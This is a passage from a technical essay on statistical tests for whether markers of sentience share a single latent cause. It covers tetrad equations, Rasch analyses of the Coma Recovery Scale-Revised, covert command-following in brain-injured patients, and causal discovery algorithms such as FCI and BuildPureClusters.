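The number of classes has to be small because, without a limit, a common cause can always be constructed. Suppes and Zanotti (1981) proved in *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?* that some latent variable makes a set of yes/no variables conditionally independent if and only if the variables have a joint probability distribution. A table that scores every system on every marker always supplies a joint distribution, which is just the proportion of systems with each pattern of scores.

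The construction gives the latent variable a different value for every possible pattern of markers, or 16 values for four markers. A system's latent value only labels its pattern. Systems with the same value therefore have identical markers, so the markers are trivially independent among them. Suppes and Zanotti concede that the variable's artificial character "severely limits its scientific interest".

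Some sets of variables have no joint distribution. Suppose that three variables, X, Y and Z, take the values 1 and −1 equally often, and that each must be the opposite of the other two. If X is the opposite of Y and Y is the opposite of Z, then X equals Z, so X cannot also be the opposite of Z. Suppes and Zanotti show that three such variables have a joint distribution exactly when the sum of their correlations is at least −1 and at most 1 plus twice the smallest correlation. Violations of these bounds occur in quantum physics. In research on markers, they could arise only if different studies had measured different pairs of markers in different populations.

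The claim that some markers have a common cause is therefore untestable by itself. To be testable, it must limit the latent variable to a few classes or to a single ordered scale on which every marker becomes more likely as the value rises. With four markers, four classes are too many, because the model has 19 unknowns and only 15 proportions to estimate them from. Rejecting the two-class model does not rule out a single cause, because the cause may have more than two levels.

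### Testing for a single ordered scale

Three assumptions define the ordered-scale model. The latent variable is a single number, the markers are independent among systems with the same value, and no marker becomes less likely as the value rises. The curve relating each marker's probability to the latent value can otherwise have any shape.

In 1984 the statistician Paul Rosenbaum proved that yes/no items satisfying these assumptions have a property called conditional association. *Conditional Association and Unidimensionality in Monotone Latent Variable Models* (Holland and Rosenbaum, 1986) extended the result to other kinds of items. To check the property, researchers divide the markers into two sets and group the systems in any way that depends only on the second set. If the property holds, any two scores that rise with the markers in the first set have a covariance of zero or more within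 each group.

The simplest version takes two markers and groups the systems by how many of the other markers they show. If there is one latent variable, systems in the same group still differ somewhat in it, and a higher value makes both markers more likely, so any remaining covariance should be positive. With two latent variables, it can be negative. Suppose six markers have the same 80% and 20% probabilities as before. If one property lies behind all six, any two have a covariance of 0.09 among systems that show exactly two of the other four. If markers 1 to 3 depend on one property and markers 4 to 6 on a second, independent property, markers 1 and 4 have a covariance of −0.049 in the same group, because a system in that group with the first property probably lacks the second.

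The test has a serious weakness when the two causes are correlated. If the two properties correlate at 0.5, the covariance in the middle group is only −0.005, and the average over all groups is slightly positive, at about 0.002. The practical versions of the test use this average, so they would accept a single scale however many systems researchers studied. The tetrad equations would reveal the second property. Markers of the same property correlate at 0.36 and markers of different properties at 0.18, so two markers of each give unequal products of about 0.130, 0.032 and 0.032. The conditional association test would miss cases like Shea's two brain processes, one of which normally triggers the other.

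A full test of conditional association is impractical because it involves a huge number of conditions, and most patterns of markers are rare or absent in real samples. Researchers therefore use partial checks, such as whether all correlations are positive or whether each marker becomes more common as the number of other markers rises. Ellis, van der Ark and Sijtsma (2025), in *An Overall Test of Pairwise Mean Conditional Covariances in IRT*, note that these checks cannot detect several latent variables if the variables are independent or positively related in a certain strong sense. They use a version of Rosenbaum's test that weights the other markers by how well they predict the pair, with the weights estimated in a separate part of the sample. Ten markers form 45 pairs, so the results must be combined into one test, and they compared 20 ways of doing this. They say theirs is the only known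 partial test that can detect such violations.

The test's main advantage over the classical tetrad test is that curved effects cannot make it wrongly reject a single cause, as long as the curves never fall.

### When tetrads hold for yes/no markers

Wang (2020), in *Causal Clustering for 1-Factor Measurement Models on Data with Various Types*, works out when the tetrad equations apply to yes/no and mixed data. They hold exactly if the latent variable is itself yes/no, because when two yes/no variables are independent given a third, their correlation is the product of their correlations with the third. Each correlation between markers is therefore a product of two loadings, as in the linear model. In the 80% and 20% example, every marker has a correlation of 0.6 with the property and 0.36 with every other marker.

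The other case in Wang's analysis is a continuous latent variable with a normal distribution. Each yes/no marker has an underlying continuous trait and is present when that trait exceeds a cutoff. The result depends on how many of the four markers are yes/no:

- With one yes/no marker and three linear ones, all three tetrad differences still vanish.
- With two yes/no markers, only one is guaranteed to vanish, the one in which neither product pairs the two yes/no markers with each other.
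- With four yes/no markers, the equations hold only approximately.

The approximation is good if every cutoff is at the median, so that each marker appears in half the systems. The covariance of two markers is then arcsin(ρ)/(2π), where ρ is the correlation of the underlying traits, and arcsin(ρ) differs from ρ by less than 10% for correlations up to 0.65. In the one-factor example with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, all three products of correlations were 0.168. After a split at the median, they become 0.0734, 0.0726 and 0.0723, and only an enormous sample would show that they differ. But the products have shrunk by more than half, so real differences between the products of the traits' correlations would be harder to detect too.

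Unevenly split yes/no markers cause more trouble. Wang simulated five latent variables with four markers each and ran an algorithm that uses tetrads to group markers by their latent cause. With 2,000 systems, the groups it found were reliably correct for every type of data. When yes/no markers were unevenly split, however, it left many of them out, and the average share of a true group it recovered fell from 0.8 to below 0.4 as the number of causal links between the latent variables increased. Splitting a trait unevenly weakens its correlations, so the algorithm more often treats related markers as independent. Finer scoring reduces this weakening. Once the more finely graded of two markers has over six categories, their correlation is within 10% of the correlation between the underlying traits.

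Markers of sentience that are very rare or nearly universal in a population would split it unevenly, so tetrad tests on them would be more at risk of missing real clusters than of finding false ones.

### The Rasch model and residual correlations

Medical researchers usually test for a single scale with a stricter model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. It gives every item a curve of the same shape:

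probability that item i is present = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − bᵢ))

Here θ is the person's position on the latent scale and bᵢ is the item's difficulty. A person whose position equals the difficulty shows the item half the time. The probability rises to 73% one unit above the difficulty and 88% two units above it. Because the curves differ only in difficulty, the number of items a person shows contains all the information the items give about θ. The partial credit model extends the Rasch model to items with several ordered categories. The Rasch model is a special case of the ordered-scale model, so data can violate it merely because some items are more sensitive than others.

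To check local independence, analysts estimate θ for each person and calculate residuals, the differences between observed and expected scores. If a person has a 73% chance of showing an item under the model, the residual is 0.27 if the item is present and −0.73 if it is absent. Wendy Yen's Q3 statistic, introduced in 1984, is the correlation between two items' residuals across people. A clearly positive Q3 suggests that the items share something besides θ. The expected value under local independence is slightly negative, roughly −1/(k − 1) for k items, because analysts estimate θ from the same items. For six items that is −0.2, so even a Q3 of zero may indicate local dependence.

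Another check is to look for patterns across all the residuals at once. *Exploratory factor analysis and Rasch analysis to assess the structural validity*, a study of a questionnaire on social care, applies principal component analysis to the residuals to see whether the variation left after the main dimension is random. Both checks work best when a few items share an extra cause. If two closely correlated causes each affect half of the items, the estimate of θ blends them and the residuals show little sign of a second cause.

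### The Coma Recovery Scale-Revised

Researchers have applied these tests to the behaviour of patients recovering from severe brain injuries, which comes close to being a marker of sentience. The standard instrument for assessing this behaviour is the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised (CRS-R). *Clinical Validation of the SECONDs Tool for Evaluating Disorders of Consciousness* describes it as 23 items in six subscales, covering auditory, visual, motor, oromotor and verbal, communication, and arousal functions. The items in each subscale range from reflexes at the lowest level to behaviours that require cognition at the highest, and the total score runs from 0 to 23.

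Clinicians use the scale to tell whether a patient is in the vegetative state (awake but showing no signs of awareness), is in the minimally conscious state (showing slight but reproducible signs), or has emerged from the minimally conscious state. *From dawn to dusk* explains that the examiner starts with the highest item of each subscale and moves down until the patient meets the criteria for one. Items within a subscale therefore depend on one another by design, so the tests for a single dimension check for local independence between the six subscales.

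La Porta and colleagues (2013), in *Can we scientifically and reliably measure the level of consciousness*, assessed 129 patients at two time points in two rehabilitation wards, an intermediate care facility and two nursing homes in Italy. They fitted a Rasch model to the 258 observations, but first had to correct the visual subscale because patients at the same overall level had different visual scores depending on the cause of their brain injury. Something other than the single latent variable was therefore affecting those scores. After the correction, the model passed its overall fit test (chi-square 27.8 with 21 degrees of freedom, p = 0.146), and they report that the scale is unidimensional and locally independent.

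Gerrard, Zafonte and Giacino (2014) avoided this problem because all their patients had traumatic injuries. They analysed the subscale scores of 180 rehabilitation inpatients with disorders of consciousness in a randomised drug trial. A one-factor model fitted the data, and the residual correlations indicated that the subscales were independent apart from the factor. The model still fitted when they required all six loadings to be equal. This requirement is demanding because, in standardised form, it makes all 15 correlations among the subscales the same, which leaves 14 constraints to test instead of the nine for an ordinary one-factor model.

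With 180 patients, though, such a test cannot rule out two very closely correlated factors, because telling them apart can take thousands of cases. Awareness and general alertness could be that closely correlated in patients recovering from coma.

In *Determining the Hierarchy of Coma Recovery Scale-Revised Rating Scale Categories*, Weaver, Cogan and colleagues (2022) fitted the partial credit model to data from 262 patients to test whether the difficulty of the scale's 29 scoring categories matches the accepted diagnostic criteria. Because of this aim, the study uses a single dimension as its framework and does not compare it with two. Using objects functionally was the hardest category for patients to achieve. Six categories were out of the expected order. Four of these are considered compatible with the vegetative state but were harder than visual fixation, the easiest sign of minimal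 consciousness. The patients' positions on the scale correlated at 0.86 with their diagnosed states, partly because the diagnostic criteria refer to the same behaviours.

A patient's Rasch score can change while the diagnosis stays the same. In *Interpreting Change in Disorders of Consciousness Using the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised*, Weaver, Cogan and colleagues (2024) converted 180 trial participants' total scores on the scale into Rasch measures from 0 to 100 and compared them over four weeks. The scores of 115 participants changed by more than measurement error could explain, but 29 of these participants stayed in the same diagnostic state.

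He, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-centered reassessment of CRS-R in disorders of consciousness*, applied a form of matrix factorisation to the subscale scores of 124 patients and described the scale with two components. They interpret one, which depends mainly on the visual (weight 0.895) and auditory (0.276) subscales, as awareness. The other depends mainly on the motor (0.705) and arousal (0.568) subscales. Together, the two components separated vegetative from minimally conscious patients with 94% accuracy in 420 records from other studies.

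This is not evidence of two latent causes. He and colleagues fixed the number of components at two in advance because two dimensions are easy to plot and interpret, and the method would have returned two components even for data with a single cause. The accuracy is also circular in the same way as the correlation of 0.86. Their list of misclassified patients is more informative, because it shows that patients with the same total can have very different subscale scores. Two patients diagnosed as being in a minimally conscious state both had a total of 5. One scored 4 on the auditory subscale, which means consistently following commands, and zero on the visual, motor and arousal subscales. The other scored zero on the auditory and visual subscales and 3 on the motor subscale. Such profiles are improbable if a single variable drives all six scores. A few of them may be scoring errors or have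 local explanations, such as drooping eyelids that make a patient seem impossible to rouse.

### What the single dimension could be

Even if the CRS-R does measure one dimension, the statistics would be the same whether that dimension was consciousness or something else. La Porta and colleagues call it the level of consciousness in their title, while Weaver and colleagues call it neurobehavioural function. It could also be the severity of the brain injury, since widespread damage impairs seeing, hearing, moving and speaking together.

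The developers of a scale also choose its items, and may revise the scale when an item does not fit. This can affect markers of sentience, as an analysis of another instrument, the Coma Near-Coma scale, shows. *Psychometric Properties of the Coma Near-Coma Scale for Adults* (Weaver, Liu and colleagues, 2020) fitted a Rasch model to 451 records from 48 patients. Eight of the ten items fitted, and the pain items "formed a distinct construct". *Comprehensibility in Measurement of Neurobehavioral Function in Disorders of Consciousness* (Grady-Dominguez, Mallinson and colleagues, 2025) uses a version called the CNC-8. Setting the pain items aside is reasonable for measuring recovery, but they are the most interesting items for testing whether sentience in the narrow sense, the capacity for pleasure and pain, has the same cause as the other markers. The result is worth following up, but 48 patients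 are too few to firmly establish two causes.

Loss of movement is the most serious alternative, because almost every item on the CRS-R requires a patient to move. A variation on the worked example shows that it can mislead the tests completely. Suppose that 62.5% of patients are aware, but only four in five of these can move well enough to show it. Each behavioural marker appears in 80% of patients who are both aware and able to move, and in 20% of everyone else, through reflexes or chance. Half of all patients (0.625 × 0.8) are then both aware and able to move, and the data are identical to those in the original example. The covariance of any two markers is 0.09, every tetrad difference vanishes, and the two-class model fits perfectly. However, the model separates patients who are both aware and able to move from everyone else, and a quarter of the patients in the second class are aware.

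Some brain-injured patients respond to commands in their brain activity but not in their behaviour, a condition clinicians call cognitive motor dissociation. In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned the brain of a young woman in a vegetative state while asking her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* recounts that her brain activity was similar to that of healthy volunteers.

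Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, tested 353 adults at six centres for brain responses to commands, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), electroencephalography (EEG), or both. Of the 241 patients who showed no visible response to commands, 60 (25%) had a detectable brain response. The tests missed many patients who could follow commands, detecting a brain response in only 43 (38%) of the 112 who responded visibly. More than 25% of the patients with no visible response could therefore have been following commands.

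False positives could bias the estimate in the opposite direction. In *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following on Electroencephalograms*, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) give a range of 15% to 25% for the share of behaviourally unresponsive patients with covert responses. They also test how often EEG methods find responses to commands that nobody gave. They ran ten published analyses on ordinary clinical recordings from 974 patients. Three classified 23%, 22% and 14% of patients as responding, and the rates were similar in 730 new patients. Among comatose patients 24 hours after a cardiac arrest, the same three analyses classified 12% to 27% as responding.

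The other seven analyses had false-positive rates between 0% and 7%, too low to account for a prevalence of 15% or more. Gorenshtein and colleagues traced the problem in one of the three unreliable analyses to a faulty variance estimate. Correcting it cut the false-positive rate to 0.8% in new patients, and the analysis still detected 93% of sessions in which stroke patients alternated between imagining movements and resting. These results make the exact prevalence and some individual diagnoses uncertain, but they aren't evidence that covert responses in general are an artefact. They also don't concern fMRI, the method used in the 2006 case.

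A behavioural scale can pass every test for a single dimension and still give its lowest scores to some patients who are probably conscious. Adding a brain-based marker might expose the problem. In Bodien and colleagues' figures, the correlation between following commands visibly and following them in brain activity is only about 0.14, although both are supposed to indicate the same ability. The correlation is weak partly because the brain tests are insensitive, and two markers are too few to show whether there is a second cause. But a developer who added such an item to a behavioural scale might well find that it fitted poorly and drop it. The scale would then fit better but still couldn't identify these patients.

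## What the FCI algorithm can infer from conditional independence

The tests described so far check a model that researchers have already chosen, in which one latent variable causes all the markers. Fast Causal Inference (FCI), which Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines published in 1993, does not need such a model. It tests which variables are independent given which others, and returns the features shared by all the causal graphs compatible with the results. Those graphs may contain any number of hidden common causes. Spirtes, Meek and Richardson (1995), in *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias*, worked out how to interpret the output when the data may also suffer from selection bias.

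### Removing edges

FCI begins by joining every pair of variables with an edge. It tests whether each pair is independent unconditionally, then given one other variable, then given two, and so on. It takes the conditioning variables from those still joined to one member of the pair. When a test finds independence, FCI removes the edge and records the conditioning variables as the pair's separating set. For example, if X₁ influences X₂ only through Z, the edge between X₁ and X₂ remains after the first test, but FCI removes it after conditioning on Z.

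Hidden variables make a second round of edge removals necessary, because conditioning on a common effect makes its causes dependent. For example, a flat battery or an empty tank can stop a car from starting. The two faults may be unrelated in general, but among cars that won't start, a full tank makes a flat battery more likely.

Suppose that X₃ influences X₂ and X₄, X₂ influences X₅, and X₄ influences X₁. One hidden variable influences both X₁ and X₂, and another influences both X₄ and X₅. To separate X₁ from X₅, FCI must condition on X₂ and X₄, because each lies on a path between them. But X₂ and X₄ are each a common effect of X₃ and a hidden variable, so conditioning on both opens another path through X₃. Only X₂, X₃ and X₄ together separate the pair. FCI never tries this set in its first round, because by then it has removed the edges that joined X₃ to X₁ and X₅.

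In the second round, FCI therefore draws on a wider set of variables called Possible-D-SEP, which can include variables not joined to either member of the pair. *Learning high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with latent and selection variables* (2011) gives an example of an edge that only this round removes. RFCI, a faster variant, keeps that edge, but its output is still correct about which variables cause which.

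### Orienting the ends

FCI next looks for cases in which X and Y are both joined to Z but not to each other. If Z caused either of them, it would connect X and Y, and FCI could separate them only by conditioning on Z. So if Z is not in their separating set, Z causes neither, and FCI draws an arrowhead at Z on both edges. FCI then applies further rules until no mark changes. For example, if the edge from X already has an arrowhead at Z, and Z is in the separating set of X and Y, then Z must cause Y, because otherwise both edges would have arrowheads at Z.

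FCI outputs a partial ancestral graph. An arrowhead at one end of an edge means that the variable there does not cause the other, and a tail (a plain end) means that it does, directly or indirectly. A circle means that the end is an arrowhead in some compatible graphs and a tail in others. The following table assumes no selection bias and is based on *The Greedy Fast Causal Inference (GFCI) Algorithm for Continuous Variables* (2016), a guide from the Center for Causal Discovery.

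| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A → B | A causes B, and B does not cause A. A hidden variable may also cause both. |
| A ↔ B | A hidden variable causes both, and neither causes the other. |
| A o→ B | B does not cause A. Either A causes B, a hidden variable causes both, or both of these are true. |
| A o–o B | A may cause B, B may cause A, or neither. A hidden variable may cause both, and must do so if neither causes the other. |

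If selection bias is possible, the output can also include edges with a tail at each end, which mean that both variables influence whether a system enters the data. Only the ↔ edge guarantees a hidden common cause. Its absence doesn't rule one out, because a correct output never has a ↔ edge between A and B if A causes B, even if they also share a hidden cause.

### Establishing a hidden common cause

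FCI can sometimes establish that two markers have a hidden common cause. Suppose there are two markers, X₁ and X₂, and two outside variables, X₃ and X₄. X₁ and X₂ are dependent whatever else FCI conditions on, and so are X₁ and X₃, and X₂ and X₄. The other three pairs are independent. FCI removes the edges between the independent pairs, which leaves the line X₃ – X₁ – X₂ – X₄.

FCI separated X₂ and X₃ without conditioning on X₁, so it draws arrowheads at X₁ on both of its edges, which means that X₁ does not cause X₂. It separated X₁ and X₄ without conditioning on X₂, so X₂ gets two arrowheads as well and does not cause X₁. The output is

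X₃ o→ X₁ ↔ X₂ ←o X₄

The markers are dependent, neither causes the other, and no measured variable explains the dependence, so a hidden variable must cause both. If X₁ caused X₂, whatever influences X₁ would normally affect X₂ too, so X₃ would be correlated with X₂.

Suppose every variable has a standard deviation of 1, and each marker depends with strength 0.6 on the hidden variable and 0.6 on its own outside variable. The markers then correlate at 0.36, and X₁ and X₄ are uncorrelated. But the partial correlation of X₁ and X₄ given X₂ is −0.29, because if two systems have the same X₂, the one with the higher X₄ probably has a lower value of the hidden variable, and therefore a lower X₁. X₂ and X₃ become dependent given X₁ in the same way.

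Spirtes and colleagues use this pattern to show how selection bias weakens the conclusion. It is still certain that neither marker causes the other, but they need not share a cause. Two separate hidden variables, each causing one marker, produce the same pattern if both affect a system's chance of being included in the data.

Independence can also rule out a hidden common cause. Suppose X₃ and X₄ are independent causes of X₁, and both become independent of X₂ given X₁. Then X₁ causes X₂, and no hidden variable affects both. If one did, X₁ would be a common effect of X₃ and the hidden variable, and conditioning on X₁ would leave X₃ and X₂ dependent. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020), which uses FCI to study what drives an algorithm's predictions, notes that independence patterns can count for or against hidden common causes.

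### Outside variables for AI models

Markers of a single latent variable cannot produce the X₃ – X₁ – X₂ – X₄ pattern by themselves, because they are all correlated with one another. Researchers need outside variables that influence some markers and not others.

For AI models, these could be features of training or design. Training that rewards a model for admitting ignorance might improve its score on a meta-memory test without affecting how well it learns new associations. The amount of text a model can process at once might affect how well it learns associations within a conversation but not its meta-memory. If each feature were related to its own marker but not to the other, FCI would draw a ↔ edge between the markers.

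Model size is less suitable for this role because it probably influences nearly every marker. Researchers should still measure it, because developers may give larger models more training of every kind, and training for one marker could then be correlated with the other marker through size. FCI can account for this by conditioning on size. If size is the only common cause of the two markers, conditioning on it will also remove the edge between them, which shows that their common cause was not hidden.

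Training also comes before testing, so no marker can influence a training variable. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) explains that researchers can give FCI this kind of background knowledge by forbidding certain edge marks. In one set of simulations in *Cluster-Dags as Powerful Background Knowledge For Causal Discovery* (2025), 81.3% of the algorithm's arrowheads were correct when researchers specified how groups of variables were related, up from 70.5% without that information. The share of true arrowheads it found rose less, from 46.4% to 50.1%.

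### Why FCI cannot count latent causes

If one latent variable drives all the markers, every pair of markers stays dependent no matter which other markers FCI conditions on. Only conditioning on the latent variable would make them independent, and that variable is unmeasured. FCI therefore removes no edges. It also orients none, because its first orientation rule applies only when two variables have no edge between them. Its output joins every pair of markers with an o–o edge.

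FCI gives the same output for a single latent cause, two correlated latent causes, or direct influences between every pair of markers. Dai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Latent Variable Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* that FCI cannot distinguish Spearman's one-factor model with four markers from a graph in which all four are directly connected. The tetrad equations can distinguish these two models.

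FCI can distinguish two latent causes from one if the two are completely unrelated, because markers of different causes are then independent and the graph splits into two unconnected groups. It can also distinguish a single latent cause from a marker that causes all the others. But it would give the same result for Shea's two linked brain processes as for a single cause.

Outside variables don't enable FCI to determine how many latent variables lie behind a set of markers. Suppose that each of three markers has its own outside variable, and that FCI joins every pair of markers with a ↔ edge. One latent variable behind all three would produce this output, but so would three latent variables, each behind a different pair. Wang (2023) notes in *Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning* that FCI cannot identify how many latent variables a group of measured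 variables shares.

More data do not help FCI either. Ni (2026) explains in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* that a larger sample shows the distribution of the data more accurately, but cannot distinguish between explanations that imply the same distribution. The one-factor model and its rivals can differ in their distributions, but they imply the same conditional independences, and FCI uses only those.

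### Completeness

FCI is limited by the information it uses, so better rules for drawing the marks would not help. According to *Federated Causal Discovery Across Heterogeneous Datasets under Latent Confounding* (2026), the original algorithm had five orientation rules, which found every arrowhead that the independences determine but not every tail. Zhang (2008), in *On the completeness of orientation rules for causal discovery*, added more rules and proved that the full set is complete. With these rules and under standard assumptions, FCI finds everything about the causal structure that dependence and independence alone determine. If it returns only circles for a set of markers, no other method could infer more from the same independences.

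Going further requires information beyond conditional independence, such as the sizes of covariances, which the tetrad equations use. Researchers can also run FCI on the latent variables themselves once another algorithm has found them. The shape of the relationships between variables can also help. *LNML-based Causal Discovery with Latent Confounders* (2026) compares how compactly the data can be described assuming that A causes B and assuming that B causes A, and treats a small difference as a sign of a hidden common cause. In simulations with 200 to 1,000 systems and only two observed variables, this measure distinguished direct influence from a hidden common cause almost perfectly when the effects followed cubic curves, scoring between 0.94 and 1 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. With linear effects it scored between 0.27 and 0.66, which is no better than guessing.

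### Assumptions and feedback loops

FCI's guarantees depend on faithfulness and the causal Markov condition. Under the Markov condition, if the graph includes all common causes, each variable is independent of everything it does not affect, given its direct causes. Spirtes and colleagues point out that deterministic relationships can violate faithfulness. Researchers should therefore not include both a total score and all the items that add up to it. CCD's guide also requires independent cases.

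The original theory excluded feedback loops, but markers could easily form one, as when better memory helps learning and learning improves memory. Mooij and Claassen (2020), in *Constraint-Based Causal Discovery using Partial Ancestral Graphs in the presence of Cycles*, proved that FCI's output remains correct and complete with feedback, assuming no selection bias, a unique solution for every subset of the model's equations, and a version of faithfulness adapted to loops. Under these conditions, no conditioning set can separate two variables in the same loop. If all the markers belonged to one loop, FCI would join every pair, just as it does for a single latent cause.

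The independence tests must also be reliable and suit the data. Ni lists partial correlations for normally distributed variables, contingency tables for categorical variables and kernel methods for curved relationships. Contingency tables need many cases. For example, conditioning on eight yes/no markers divides the systems into 256 groups, so a study of 200 systems would have fewer than one system per group on average.

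A single latent cause is an especially hard case for conditional independence tests. Suppose ten markers each have a loading of 0.7, so that any two correlate at 0.49. Their partial correlation is 0.33 given one other marker, but 0.10 given all eight others, because the eight together predict most of the variance in the latent variable. With twenty markers, the partial correlation given all the others is 0.05. To have a 90% chance of detecting these weak dependences at the 1% level, a study needs about 1,500 systems for ten markers and 6,000 for twenty.

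With 200 systems and ten markers, the test would miss the dependence almost nine times in ten, and FCI would then remove the edge. In principle, any independence among the markers is evidence against a single latent cause shared by all of them, but in a small sample, a single cause can also produce a graph with many missing edges.

The number of tests makes this worse. With ten markers, each pair has 256 possible conditioning sets, and one mistaken finding of independence is enough to remove the edge between them. Ramsey, Andrews and Spirtes (2025), in *Efficient Latent Variable Causal Discovery*, call this the repeated testing problem.

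### Accuracy in simulations

FCI's successors are designed to reduce these errors. *A Hybrid Causal Search Algorithm for Latent Variable Models* (Ogarrio, Spirtes and Ramsey, 2016) introduced one of them, GFCI. It first searches for the graph without hidden variables that best balances fit and simplicity, then uses independence tests to remove edges from that graph, and finally applies FCI's orientation rules. Ogarrio and colleagues proved that GFCI gives the correct answer in the large-sample limit.

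CCD's guide reports how GFCI performed on simulated networks with 1,000 variables, 50 hidden variables and 1,000 edges. The table compares it with FCI+, a faster relative of FCI, in samples of 200 and 2,000 cases.

| | FCI+, 200 | FCI+, 2,000 | GFCI, 200 | GFCI, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported edges that join the right pair | 77% | 74% | 98% | 100% |
| True edges found | 71% | 93% | 81% | 94% |
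| Reported arrowheads that are correct | 37% | 40% | 96% | 98% |
| Reported ↔ edges that are correct | 2% | 4% | 76% | 74% |
| True ↔ edges found | 2% | 7% | 2% | 33% |

GFCI is far more accurate overall, but the last two rows are the most relevant to finding hidden common causes. GFCI found almost none of the ↔ edges with 200 cases and a third of them with 2,000.

Ramsey and colleagues' algorithm, FCIT, also starts by searching for the best-scoring graph. It then follows the paths that could connect two variables and tests only conditioning sets that would block them. If removing an edge would leave a graph that is not a valid partial ancestral graph, FCIT restores the edge.

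In simulations with 20 measured variables and samples of 200 to 5,000, FCIT was among the best methods at drawing arrowheads correctly, and plain FCI was the worst. With 100 measured variables, 10 hidden ones and 1,000 cases, 99% of FCIT's arrowheads agreed with the true causal order, compared with 79% for GFCI and 65% for FCI. But none of FCIT's ↔ edges corresponded to a real hidden common cause. About 6% of GFCI's and 4% of FCI's did, and no method reached 10%. Ramsey and colleagues advise interpreting these edges cautiously in large models.

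GFCI's ↔ edges did much better in the earlier simulations, but those networks were sparser, with an average of two edges per variable. Ramsey and colleagues' networks had at least six, and many of the effects were close to zero. They also tested a deliberately crude method called LV-Dumb, which cannot draw ↔ edges. It matched FCIT's accuracy on arrowheads and tails almost exactly, so high overall accuracy is little evidence that an algorithm can detect hidden common causes.

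A ↔ edge is fragile because it depends on tests finding no dependence, which can happen just because the sample is small. Suppose X₃ influences X₁ with strength 0.3, X₁ influences X₂ with strength 0.33, X₄ influences X₂, and X₁ and X₂ have no hidden common cause. The correlation between X₃ and X₂ is then about 0.1. With 200 systems, a test at the 1% level misses this correlation 88% of the time, and FCI will usually draw X₁ ↔ X₂, wrongly indicating a hidden common cause. With 2,000 systems, the test misses it about 3% of the time. Studies that use outside variables to look for a common cause of sentience markers would therefore need samples in the thousands, unless the effects were strong.

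*FoundCause* (Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) bases its decisions on a neural network trained on simulated causal models instead of independence tests. For each pair of variables, the network estimates one probability of direct influence and another of a hidden common cause, so it can report both for the same pair, which FCI's edge marks cannot do. On 14 real and partly simulated data sets, it narrowly beat the best of 18 other methods at recovering directed edges, scoring 0.531 against 0.516 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Its inferences about new data also depend on the simulated models used in training, and nobody knows which simulations would resemble the causes of sentience markers.

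## Algorithms that find the number of latent causes

Unlike FCI, an algorithm that compares tetrad differences across many overlapping sets of four markers can count latent causes. *Learning the Structure of Linear Latent Variable Models* (Silva, Scheines and colleagues, 2006) presented one such algorithm, BuildPureClusters. It doesn't require the user to specify how many latent variables there are or which markers they influence.

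### BuildPureClusters on six markers

In Shea's imaginary case, let the local process produce markers 1, 2 and 3, and the long-range process markers 4, 5 and 6. Suppose every loading is 0.7 and the two processes correlate at 0.5. Markers of the same process then correlate at 0.49, and markers of different processes at 0.245.

The algorithm starts by joining every pair of markers. It separates two markers if they are uncorrelated, or if they become uncorrelated given a third marker, but no pair here meets either condition. It then looks for proof that no latent variable directly influences both members of a pair. For markers 1 and 4, the proof has three parts:

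- Markers 1, 2, 3 and 4 pass all three tetrad tests, because every product is 0.49 × 0.245 = 0.120.
- Markers 1, 4, 5 and 6 pass all three tests too, with the same products.
- Among markers 1, 2, 4 and 5, r₁₂ × r₄₅ is 0.240 but r₁₅ × r₂₄ is only 0.060.

Suppose one latent variable directly influenced both markers 1 and 4. Silva and colleagues prove that, given the two passes, this variable would have to account for all the correlations between markers 1 and 4 on one side and markers 2 and 5 on the other. The two products in the last line would then be equal. They are not equal, so the algorithm separates markers 1 and 4.

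The same argument separates all nine pairs with one marker from each process. This leaves two groups, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, in which every pair is still joined, and the algorithm assigns one latent variable to each group. If one process had produced all six markers, every product would have been 0.240, so the algorithm would have separated no pairs and reported one latent variable.

Two other rules cover arrangements where this one does not apply. All three use six markers, and under very general conditions no rule can work with fewer. Shea's imaginary battery therefore has just enough markers.

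### Discarding impure markers

Real markers are rarely all pure. *Calculation of Entailed Rank Constraints in Partially Non-Linear and Cyclic Models* gives an example in which marker 1 directly influences marker 6, and marker 10 depends on two latent variables. Removing markers 6 and 10 leaves only pure markers.

BuildPureClusters has to find such markers from the correlations. After forming its groups, it checks whether each pair of markers passes all three tetrad tests with some other pair. If a pair doesn't, one marker may influence the other, or the two may share an extra cause, so the algorithm links them. It then removes every marker that belongs to more than one group, and one marker from each linked pair. It also removes a marker whenever three markers of one latent variable fail a tetrad test with any fourth. Finally, it deletes latent variables with fewer than three markers left.

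Silva and colleagues give a worked example with 12 markers and two latent variables, in which the groups at first share markers 8 and 12. The algorithm removes both, and then must drop either marker 9 or marker 10 because the two are linked. It ends with five pure markers of one latent variable and four of the other.

With unlimited data, and if the algorithm's assumptions hold, each latent variable it reports corresponds to a different real one, so the number it reports is a minimum. If Shea's long-range process had only two markers, the algorithm would discard them and not report the process, and someone who looked only at the count would conclude that there was one cause. The discarded markers therefore need attention.

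Purification could also remove the markers that researchers trust most. Verbal report in humans requires memory and language as well as awareness, so it might depend on several latent variables. Yet the natural-kind strategy starts from cases in which people can report their experiences.

### FindOneFactorClusters

Erich Kummerfeld and Joseph Ramsey introduced a simpler algorithm, FindOneFactorClusters (FOFC), in *Causal clustering for 1-factor measurement models* (2016). It works with triples of markers. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian Rank Constraint for Learning Structure of Nonlinear Latent Variable Models*, set out its three stages:

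1. For each triple, add every other marker in turn and run the tetrad tests on the resulting set of four. Keep the triple as pure only if every set passes.
2. Enlarge each pure triple by adding any marker that forms a pure triple with every pair already in the cluster.
3. Select the largest cluster, delete all the clusters that overlap with it, and repeat until none are left.

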